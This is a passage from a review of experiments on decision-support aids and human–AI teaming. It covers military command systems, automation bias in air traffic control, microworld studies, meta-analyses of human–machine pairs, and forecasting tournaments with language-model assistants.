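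The programme's last experiment, as planned in Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, would compare eight six-person teams on standard equipment with eight that had both the display and five and a half hours of special training. The first group needed one day per team and the second two, a total of 144 officer-days, not counting instructors and observers. A better score in the second group could come from the training rather than the display, though five earlier teams that had used the display without the training offered some help in separating the two effects. Scoring still required judgement despite the realism, and Johnston and colleagues describe getting raters to agree on a team's performance as a major challenge.

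### Battles with plenty of information

TADMUS tested whether a better display would help officers use the data they had. DARPA's Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control programme (MDC2), which ran from 2004 to 2007, examined how much of the data officers understood. The US Army was considering lightly armoured units with drones, ground sensors and long-range weapons, which would survive by finding the enemy first. American soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles with elaborate information systems and fought military professionals on a simulated battlefield. Throughout, the experimenters recorded the true situation, what the sensors had made available, and what the soldiers appeared to believe.

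Kott and colleagues report that commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time and thought their picture was more complete and accurate than it was. Some overestimated the enemy and slowed down to collect more information, while others underestimated it and ran into close combat unprepared. Commanders often did not know which areas their sensors had covered, so they could not tell whether an empty patch on the map had no enemy in it or had not been searched. Over half of their decisions were about acquiring information.

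Kott and colleagues suspect that the displays encouraged commanders to feel they were seeing everything. They describe no comparison group with poorer displays, so this remains a guess. Commanders with less information might have understood a larger share of it and still known less about the enemy. The 60% figure does show that adding a correct forecast to a commander's screen does not guarantee that the commander will believe the right thing.

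Talking to colleagues did not reliably help. In one experiment, researchers traced seven episodes of collaboration. Three improved the commander's understanding of the situation, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two strengthened a wrong interpretation because others seemed to agree with it. Seven episodes are too few to estimate how often collaboration helps, but tracing each one gives better evidence of what collaboration caused than the link between conferring and inaccuracy in the RAID staffs.

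Sharing a screen did not solve the problem either. Commanders assumed that subordinates who saw the same map understood the commander's intent, but the subordinates could not work it out from the map.

### An assistant in the command post

DARPA also paid for PAL (Personalized Assistant that Learns), an assistant meant to take over routine work for an Army brigade's staff. Fischer's *The Impact of Automated Cognitive Assistants on Situational Awareness* compared the Army's standard command-post software with the same software plus PAL. The standard software was a demanding baseline because it already let officers organise and share information.

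Twelve role players formed two teams. Eleven had retired from the Army after at least 22 years, and the twelfth was a serving major who had just used the standard software in Iraq. Both teams completed one trial with PAL and one without, in opposite orders. During operations, a significant event occurred about every ten minutes, and the team had to send headquarters a short illustrated report on it.

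| Average result | With PAL | Without PAL |
|---|---|---|
| Users' rating of the system (lower is better) | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Score on quizzes about the situation | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| Time to submit a report | 9 min 13 s | 10 min 0 s |
| Quality of reports, from 1 to 5 | 2.89 | 2.53 |

All four averages favour PAL, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The abstract gives a p-value of .057 for the users' ratings, just above the usual threshold of .05, but the results chapter gives that figure for the difference between the first and second trials. Both teams gave better ratings in the second trial, improving from 2.13 to 1.61 for the team that gained PAL and from 2.04 to 1.98 for the team that lost it. Because the teams used PAL in opposite orders, its effect is the difference between those two improvements, for which Fischer gives a p-value of .125.

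Even that figure treats the role players as 12 independent people, although the six on each team shared its successes and mistakes. The experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. Many participants had little experience with PAL before their training, and a few remained only marginally capable with the tools. A staff that had used PAL for months might have gained more, or might have stopped using the parts that didn't help.

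### Cues for what a commander has missed

A newer aid is meant to draw operators' attention to information they have overlooked. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), participants used several large screens to protect a convoy with three drones while an eye tracker followed their gaze. When there was an important change, such as the loss of a drone, the display added a message, a change of colour or a blinking box only if the participant had not looked at the right place within three seconds.

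Jei and colleagues tested an aid intended for mission commanders on 25 students with an average age of 22, most of them in officer training. Each student played once with the aid's cues and once without. Their scores, which combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and reports of late air strikes, were significantly higher with the cues. The cues did not significantly change how long the students took to make their first decision after an interruption.

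The improvement appeared only among participants who played without the cues first. Those who began with the cues scored about the same both times. A practice effect could produce this pattern even if the cues helped both groups equally. Suppose the cues add ten points and a second attempt adds another ten. People who get the cues second then gain 20 points, while people who get them first show no change, because practice offsets the loss of the cues. Averaging the difference between cued and uncued scores over both orders would still give the cues' true effect of ten points. Jei and colleagues also consider the possibility that novices benefit less from the cues, which this design cannot distinguish from a practice effect. Testing people who already knew the simulator well would help separate the two.

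88% of the participants said they had not noticed the cues. The cues may still have guided their eyes without their remembering it. If so, asking operators whether an aid helped them would be a poor way to find out.

### When the forecast is wrong

The cues in that experiment came from the simulator's own record of events, so they were right about what had happened. Predictions can be wrong, and air traffic control is a good field for studying the effects of wrong predictions because much of a controller's job is predicting which aircraft will come too close to each other.

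Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers software that predicted such conflicts. In the first experiment, the software was reliable, and the controllers performed better with less mental effort. In the second, it was imperfect, and controllers detected one conflict better without it. This is close to automation bias as defined earlier. The aircraft were visible on the radar, but a controller with a usually reliable aid had less reason to look for them.

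Such a result does not make the aid harmful overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers detect 90% of conflicts alone, 98% when the software gives a correct warning, and 60% when it fails to warn them. If the software misses a share q of conflicts, it improves detection as long as

98(1 − q) + 60q > 90,

which holds when q is below about 21%. Software that missed 5% would raise overall detection to 96%. Yet the conflicts it missed, one in 20, would account for about half of all those the controllers still overlooked. An agency would therefore need to know how often the software fails, as well as how controllers respond when it does.

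Experts' response to the first failure of a trusted aid is difficult to measure because each controller can experience it only once and so provides a single observation. If the experimenters add more failures, the controller learns to distrust the aid, so the later failures no longer involve a trusted aid.

Controllers do seem to notice when an aid is unreliable. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), controllers performed significantly worse when the aid was imperfect, and they then felt more confident about working without it than when it was reliable. They performed slightly worse when the software tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to give false alarms, but the difference was marginal. A difference would make sense, since a controller can check a false alarm but has nothing to prompt a check when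 the software misses a conflict.

### Software that sits the controllers' exam

Air traffic controllers now routinely work with forecasts. According to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, operational tools predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do about them. They work on Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Carvell and colleagues used exercises from NATS's course for new trainees to test software that issues the instructions itself.

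The software controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exams while instructors watched and wrote reports. A certified assessor then graded it on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The team left out radio communication and human factors such as attitude to training. In January 2025, Falcon, which searches for efficient routes, was satisfactory only in coordination. Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, failed in all four areas. Its developers revised it using the assessor's comments, and in August it passed in all but safety. If the second round reused the same three exams, some of that progress may be specific to them.

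The safety grades show why expert observers are useful. The assessor noted that both programs kept aircraft the required distance apart. But controllers must also ensure separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. The assessor listed six cases where Hawk failed to do this and one unsafe instruction, all of which a count of near-collisions would have missed.

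At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by software. The instructors agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59 between them, and were about as consistent when scoring software as when scoring trainees.

These exams measure the machine alone. They don't show how well a controller would perform with Hawk's suggestions, or whether the controller would notice an instruction that is safe only if nothing unexpected happens. Such an instruction could be hard to notice because it usually works.

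*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool used in the control room of a high-voltage grid company. It recommends several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the choice to the operator. The paper calls it one of the first AI-based tools in such a control room and says that their use there is still at an early stage. A simulator trial could give operators the same overloads with and without the plans, and include some overloads for which every plan is poor.

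### Automation bias in a public sample

Simulator studies with professional operators have too few participants to show which kinds of people are most likely to follow a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants identified aircraft, and some received advice from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

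A sample this large can reveal a curve that a study of eight teams could not. But the participants were members of the public, with no training in identifying aircraft and no career or crew at risk. They also saw the aid for the first time in the survey, whereas a controller may use the same software every day and learn where it fails. Experience could make professionals better at spotting bad recommendations, or years of correct ones could lead them to stop checking. General knowledge of AI may also matter less in a control room than knowledge of the particular tool.

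## Laboratory experiments and their pooled results

Laboratory researchers often use microworlds, simplified computer simulations of a changing system such as a ship under attack or a company with a new product. They do this because air traffic controllers and naval officers are hard to recruit, while most people can learn a simple computer game in half an hour. The psychologists Berndt Brehmer and Dietrich Dörner helped found this approach. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, explain that microworlds keep some of the complexity of real work but give experimenters enough control to identify what caused a difference. The drawback is that the players are usually students with only an hour or two of experience with the task.

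### Why people overshoot

Many microworlds contain delays, which people handle badly. Suppose the manager of a relief warehouse aims to keep 100 tents in stock. The warehouse normally hands out 20 a week and orders 20 a week, and each order takes three weeks to arrive. In week 1 a storm raises demand to 60, so the stock falls to 60. Demand then returns to 20 and stays there. At the end of each week, the manager orders the usual 20 tents plus any shortfall from 100, or fewer than 20 if the stock is above 100.

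| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tents in stock | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 180 | 180 | 140 | 100 | 60 |
| Tents ordered | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

The manager orders the missing 40 tents three times, because the stock looks the same in weeks 2 and 3 as it did in week 1. The stock then climbs to 180, the manager orders nothing for six weeks, and by week 13 the stock has fallen to 60 again, even though there has been no other storm. A manager who counted the tents already on order would buy 60 in week 1 and 20 in every later week, and the stock would return to 100 in week 4 and stay there.

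John Sterman, who studies complex systems at MIT, found in experiments in the 1980s that people make this kind of mistake. Gary and Wood, in *Testing the Effects of a System Dynamics Decision Aid*, give two reasons for it. People only partly understand which things affect which others and how long the effects take, and even when they understand this well, they cannot work out in their heads how the system will behave. Players of such games also soon stop improving, although their decisions are still far from the best possible. This may be because they don't connect results with the decisions that caused them, just as the warehouse manager may no longer connect the surplus tents that arrive in weeks 5 and 6 with the orders of weeks 2 and 3.

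A forecasting aid could prevent this by adding up the orders on their way and showing in week 2 that the stock will be back at 100 in week 4. Several experimenters have tried the more ambitious approach of teaching players how the whole system works.

### Showing people how the system works

Gary and Wood distinguish three kinds of help. Outcome feedback tells players how they did, such as how much profit they made. Feedforward gives them a rule to follow. Cognitive feedback explains how the parts of the system affect one another. In an experiment by Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, players managed a simulated software project with one of the three, and those with cognitive feedback did best. A rule can stop working when conditions change. For example, a rule to order the missing tents once and then wait three weeks fails if deliveries start taking five weeks.

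Langley and Morecroft gave some of their players a map of causes and effects. According to Gary and Wood, these players did better than a group that received only outcome feedback, and they kept their gains in later rounds without the map, but by then the other group had almost caught up. The map seems to have helped people learn faster without much improving their eventual performance, which is still valuable to someone who has to manage a crisis on the first attempt.

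Gary and Wood tested a similar map on 99 business students, who each set prices and production capacity for a new product over ten simulated years. The 54 students with the map could click on any arrow for an explanation. They gave more accurate answers on a test of how the market worked, probably because of the map, since it was randomly assigned. Students with more accurate answers also tended to earn more, but this is a correlation, and a student who is good at such games might do well on the test and in the market without one causing the other.

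Decision aids can improve people's decisions without improving their understanding. Tremblay, Gagnon and colleagues (2016), in *A cognitive prosthesis for complex decision-making*, tested IMAGE, a set of tools that lets people run simulations of a complex situation and see its structure in diagrams. Participants managed a military convoy with a desktop version, an immersive version or no tools. The tools helped people make better decisions, but once the experimenters took them away, those who had used them understood the structure of the problem no better than those who had not. Since IMAGE was meant to increase understanding, the result is disappointing, though it may matter less to an organisation that can rely on having the tools for every decision.

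### Skill after the aid is gone

Some critics fear that using an aid will leave people with worse judgement than if they had never had one. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop judgement by repeatedly exercising it, so officers who defer to software will not develop it. They cite research in which people accepted wrong recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, but this is evidence of what people do while an aid is present, not of what they can do without one after years of use.

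In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 126 people, recruited online, steer a ship among six others, one of which was either hunting or shadowing them. Players had to decide which ship was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing them, and could change course to provoke a response. They played eight rounds without help, then 16 with software that highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, then two more without the software.

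With the software, players' accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points to 75%, a large improvement (1.03 standard deviations). The software alone was 87% accurate. When it highlighted the wrong ship, players followed it 71% of the time. The published averages imply that they rejected correct advice in roughly 9% of rounds and wrong advice in roughly 4%, so overriding the software lowered their accuracy on balance.

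In the last two rounds, accuracy fell significantly below its starting level. Patton and colleagues had expected the opposite, because software that pointed to a ship should have left players free to study how a hostile ship behaves. They think that keeping track of all the movements left players no memory to spare for learning.

This is the clearest sign of harm in these experiments, but it is small and rests on two rounds per person at the end of a 45-minute session. No group played all 26 rounds alone, so it is unclear how much skill people gain from practice or whether they try less hard at the end. Even a well-measured drop after 16 rounds would be weak evidence about officers who use an aid for ten years. They could lose far more skill, or could maintain it through regular exercises without the software.

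Langley and Morecroft's players, by contrast, kept their gains. One plausible reason is that they had to work out each decision themselves using the map, while the highlighted ship gave the other players an answer. But IMAGE was also meant to explain, and its users showed no benefit afterwards. An experiment could test this by giving one group answers and another group explanations for the same task, then comparing both with people who had practised alone for just as long.

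### Help that competes for attention

Half of the players in Patton and colleagues' experiment also saw a line of text explaining each highlight, such as how many of a ship's recent moves had matched the player's. Reading an explanation takes attention away from the ships, and these players were no more accurate than the others, though they trusted the software slightly more (5.49 compared with 5.03 on a seven-point scale).

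*Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* identifies the same difficulty in tasks that keep changing while the player decides. Watching the system and choosing an action draw on the same attention, and the paper's two studies found that some kinds of help made performance worse.

Hodgetts and colleagues tested two displays in a microworld where a player defends a ship by classifying up to ten aircraft at a time and firing at the hostile ones. Both displays had already improved players' situation awareness. One showed when each aircraft would reach the ship, and the other listed recent changes, such as an aircraft's loss of height. Of 62 students, 21 used the first display, 20 used the second and 21 used neither. In half of the four-minute games, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while the student answered questions from a simulated superior.

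| | No aid | Arrival times | List of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds until first action after the interruption | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Shifts of gaze between parts of the screen in the first 3 seconds | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Both displays slowed students down, although they should have helped them catch up. Type of display accounted for about 13% of the variation in restart times between students. A delay of about half a second would rarely matter in itself. More seriously, students shown the arrival times destroyed hostile aircraft significantly later, when the aircraft were closer to the ship, even in uninterrupted games. This difference was not statistically significant for students shown the list of changes.

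Students spent only 4 to 7% of their time looking at either display after an interruption. Those without an aid looked around the edge of the radar, while those with one stared at the centre. Hodgetts and colleagues suspect that a busier screen narrowed the students' attention. The experiment was also a slightly unfair test of the list of changes. The list's main use would be to reveal a dangerous change that happened while the operator was looking away, but no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or in the 20 seconds before or after it.

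Correct and relevant information can also go unused. In another microworld, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory sent units to capture targets on a grid. Each report of a target's position had a 50% chance of being exactly right and was otherwise one square off, so several reports together could often fix the position with certainty. People took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, differences that could easily be due to chance. A program that combined the reports perfectly became much faster when it had more of them, so the extra reports contained useful information that people didn't use.

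In a second version, 28 pairs of students shared the work, one reading the intelligence and the other moving the units. Letting each partner see everything did not significantly change their speed, but it lowered their trust in each other and their ratings of their own situation awareness, which fell from 3.32 to 3.04 out of 4. Half of the reports came from a source that was right 90% of the time and half from one that was right 10% of the time. Pairs captured a target in about 11 seconds with correct labels on the sources, 13 with no labels and 17 with the labels swapped. Only the swapped labels made a statistically significant difference. Designers who want to put a likelihood beside every forecast have reason to be careful, because wrong likelihoods could slow users down.

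### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the machine alone, and people using the machine. To compare tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and predicting house prices, the researchers divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation. This gives a measure called Hedges' g, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

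People with the machine did better than people alone (average g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with the machine outperformed about 74% of those without it. But on average the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), so they did not achieve complementarity, which is hard to reach even in theory.

Pairs of people and machines outperformed both the person and the machine working alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this contrast with two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. Both tasks used similar participants, the same kind of screen and equally accurate software.

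| Correct answers | Person alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If each question had two possible answers and people and software made independent errors, people settled about 86% of their disagreements with the software correctly for the birds and about 60% for the reviews. Always following the software would have settled 69% of the disagreements over reviews correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People and software may also have tended to misidentify different birds, which would have made their errors easier to correct.

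Organisations are most likely to buy software that outperforms their staff, but staff tend to make the results of such software worse. Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that organisations should remove the people. In work such as bail decisions, a few rare errors can do more harm than many common ones, and people might be worth keeping if they prevent those rare errors, even if keeping them lowers average accuracy somewhat.

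The average gain over people alone, 0.64, may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish successes but not failures. The comparison with the better of the two is slightly too strict, because researchers identify the better one from the same data and its score therefore includes some luck, as with the best of the six planning tools in the Air Force's experiment. The results also vary so much that neither average is a good prediction for any particular tool.

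### Few tasks like command or policy

The supplement to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* counts 336 results from tasks in which people chose between options or gave a number, and 34 from tasks in which they produced something, such as a text. Images were the most common material, with 164 results, followed by text with 96. The unit of analysis is the individual, so the averages are weak evidence about a staff whose members divide the work and argue about it.

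Vaccaro and colleagues did not record whether a decision changed the situation for the next one, or whether an opponent could respond. In a typical task, such as identifying a bird's species, the answer doesn't affect later decisions and there is no opponent. The search dates also exclude the experiments with RAID, CADET, COMPOEX and TADMUS, none of which separately measured the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together in any case.

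Planning is partly a creative task, and the pairs did better on creative tasks (g = 0.19) than on decisions (g = −0.27). But 0.19 is not significantly different from zero, and how well the pairs write a text is a poor guide to how well they would write a plan that an enemy will try to defeat.

Few of the experiments let people find out when the machine was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the review. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and did not tell participants the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions that did.

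| Average g against the better of the two | Without the right answers | With the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Experiments in which the machine explained its output | −0.31 | 0.30 |

These figures suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against the right answer. The evidence is limited, since only 24 results came from experiments that gave participants both explanations and right answers. None of the studies varied whether participants received the answers, so those that gave them may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a g of −0.23 applies to people who have worked with a tool for months.

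Feedback on results does little in microworlds with delays, but it helps here because someone who sees the right answer after each photograph learns at once whether to trust the software more or less. In the warehouse, the stock in week 6 is the result of five weeks of orders and a storm, so the manager can't tell from it which order was the mistake. Much of government is more like the warehouse than the photograph task. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or late feedback can prevent learning.

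### The 2026 update

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new review in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents update it by searching for new papers as they appear, deciding which qualify and extracting the numbers. It covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, so it has almost no papers in common with the earlier review.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
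| Average g against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Average g against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

The pattern is the same with much newer AI. In the earlier review, results against the better of the two had improved with each year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, which could have meant that designers were learning to build better pairs. The new figure does not support this, although the two reviews are hard to compare because they cover different kinds of AI.

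Most experiments with generative AI still don't test the machine alone. The comparison between human-machine pairs and people alone rests on 451 experiments. The stricter comparison, which also requires results for the machine alone, rests on only 54, and those may not be typical. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments probably used weaker models than those now available. Stronger models should help people more. But if people keep the final say and continue to reject good advice, the gap between the pair and the machine alone could widen.

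Errors by the agents are another possible weakness. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check 30 more. That model agreed with 90% of the first decisions on which papers to consider and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. These checks are reassuring about the numbers, but less so about papers the search missed.

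Pairs did better against both standards when the person and the machine had separate parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further study, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other respects. The earlier review had found only three such experiments and no significant benefit. Dividing the work also requires a task with separable parts, but in a battle the forecast of the enemy's moves depends on the commander's own moves.

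## Forecasting tournaments with and without machine help

In a forecasting tournament, unlike in most laboratory tasks, nobody knows the answers at the start. The organisers publish questions about world events, each with a closing date and a rule for settling it. One question from 2019 asked what petrol would cost in Nairobi that November and specified the database that would settle it. Forecasters give a probability for every possible outcome and can revise it as news comes in. After the closing date, the organisers check what happened and score everyone. Tournaments are also a good test of language models because the models can't have memorised the outcomes, as they may have with older questions.

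The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If p is the probability given to an event, o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and N is the number of forecasts, the score is

(1/N) × Σ (p − o)².

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by 30 June. If they sign, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they don't, it is 0.8², or 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 80% can expect an average of 0.16 by reporting 80%, but 0.20 by reporting 100% or 60%. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for every outcome, including "no", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

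The rule penalises overconfidence heavily, and overconfidence seems to be common among officials. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries. Statements that they considered 90% likely were true less than two thirds of the time. The statements covered present facts as well as future events, so the study did not test forecasting alone. Someone who says 90% about things that happen 60% of the time averages 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50%. An aid that moved such estimates towards 50% would improve the score without containing any information about the world.

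### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machine predictions could improve on those of a crowd. One of the competing systems was SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports how SAGE did on 398 questions between April and November 2019. The questions covered subjects such as battle deaths, flu cases, oil prices and elections, and stayed open for 87 days on average. The forecasters were people recruited online, not intelligence analysts, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts.

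The machine predictions that forecasters saw came mainly from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series of past figures forward. They were available for only 177 of the questions, because many events have no series of past figures to project.

SAGE's developers randomly divided 547 people into three groups. One saw charts of historical data, another saw the charts with machine predictions added, and the third could also adjust the model. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people, who had neither charts nor predictions, on a separate platform. The scores below are standardised for the difficulty of each question, so they can be negative, and lower is better.

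| Group | People | Average | Median | Best quarter scored below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, on a separate platform | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and predictions | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts, predictions and an adjustable model | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Adding predictions to the charts improved the average by a negligible amount, about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Predictions might have mattered more to people who had no other data, but no group saw predictions without charts.

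Benjamin and colleagues conclude that predictions help skilled forecasters but not average ones, because the improvement was larger among the best quarter of forecasters. Skilled people may well be better at judging when to believe a model. But scores also varied more in the group with charts and predictions than in the group with charts alone, and a wider spread makes the best scores better and the worst scores worse even if nobody has become more skilful.

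The control group had a better average than any of the SAGE groups. But it also used a different website and was recruited as a separate sample, so the result doesn't show that charts and predictions do harm. Members of the control group made 148 forecasts each, compared with 134 for SAGE members, so they may have been more diligent, or their website may have been easier to use.

### Where SAGE's advantage came from

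SAGE did better when its software combined many people's forecasts into one. Its best official method scored 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best control method, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. This improvement of about 10% is the main result Benjamin and colleagues report.

However, SAGE's best method used the control group's forecasts as well as its own, so it drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues later worked out how much each part of the system had contributed to SAGE's advantage. Applying SAGE's formula for combining forecasts to the control group alone would have produced about 31% of the advantage. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought the figure to 97%, and adding the machine's forecasts supplied the remaining 3%.

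Some of SAGE's forecasters had seen machine predictions, so part of the middle contribution may be due to the machine. On questions where the strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of people who could see machine predictions were 6% better than those of people who could not. Adding the machine's forecasts directly to the pool improved accuracy by another 2 to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant by itself.

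The 10% is therefore the difference between two whole systems, each with its own website, recruits and formula. It would be useful to an agency choosing between the two, but it is weak evidence of what the predictions contributed.

Machine forecasts may be more useful when there are few human forecasters. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted a growing share of the human forecasts in a simulation, accuracy fell less if the pool included machine forecasts. An agency with a thousand questions and thirty analysts would have similarly few human forecasts per question. Training also seems to have helped. Forecasters who spent about half an hour learning about probability and how far to trust a model did 0.56 standard deviations better than those who read popular articles about forecasting.

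The people and the machine also tended to do badly on different questions. The scores of one of the best models and those of the combined human forecast had a correlation of only 0.3, which is promising for combining the two. But the researchers struggled to tell in advance which would do better on a given question. By the end of the competition, software trained to predict when the machine would beat the crowd was only slightly better than chance.

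One way around this problem is to add a second person. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a rule in which a person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. In the earlier example, where the person is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the rule would be right 82.6% of the time if all errors were independent, which is better than the machine alone. On real data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone. The same happened in the other five datasets they examined, and errors were not independent in any of the six.

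### Forecasting with a chatbot

SAGE's forecasters could see a prediction but could not ask questions about it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people a language model they could question. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six figures for the end of that year, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean and the number of commercial flights operating.

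Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, instructed to reason like a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments). Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

People's errors were 24% smaller than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the deliberately poor one. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Yet when the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the poor one was further from the truth on all six questions, and its estimate for migrants was almost six times the actual number.

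This makes it unlikely that the gain came only from the accuracy of the assistants' forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing the question in numbers made people think harder. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Another possibility is that the assistants helped mainly by giving people the rough size of the numbers. The poor assistant's estimate for flights was 46% too high, yet its users did much better on that question than either of the other groups. Participants could type in any figure, so even an estimate that far off would greatly help someone who didn't know whether thousands or millions of flights were operating. If this explanation is right, analysts who already know the rough size of the numbers would gain much less.

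One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, also had a large effect on the result. Many people seem to have confused this figure with Bitcoin's price, and those with the poor assistant did better because their answers were far higher. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the poor one, and the difference between them was significant. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data. Because there were only six questions, a different set could change either result, however many people took part.

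The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues chose the weaker model so that everyone would spend some time engaging with the questions. They think assistants are unlikely to make people forecast worse than they would without one, but acknowledge that their data can't rule it out.

A later pilot study, Ming's (2026) *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did include people without AI, as well as AI alone. Students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three on questions from Polymarket, a betting site where prices imply probabilities. Some teams had access to one of four language models. Each person entered a separate forecast, and Ming sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

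| Forecasts by | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many other tasks.

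The nine people who did better than the AI are the most interesting group, but the findings about them are the least certain. Ming sorted people after watching them work, and some of the nine may have been teammates who reached their forecasts together. The nine also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from other people's perspectives, so it is unclear whether their way of working would help anyone else. Ming plans a larger study that assigns people to ways of working where possible.

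A separate group in the pilot used a model that asked questions but gave no answers. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Unlike the people with the poor assistant in the earlier experiment, such people seem to benefit from the machine's answer itself.

### Machines alone against the best forecasters

Language models have become much better at forecasting since those experiments began. ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

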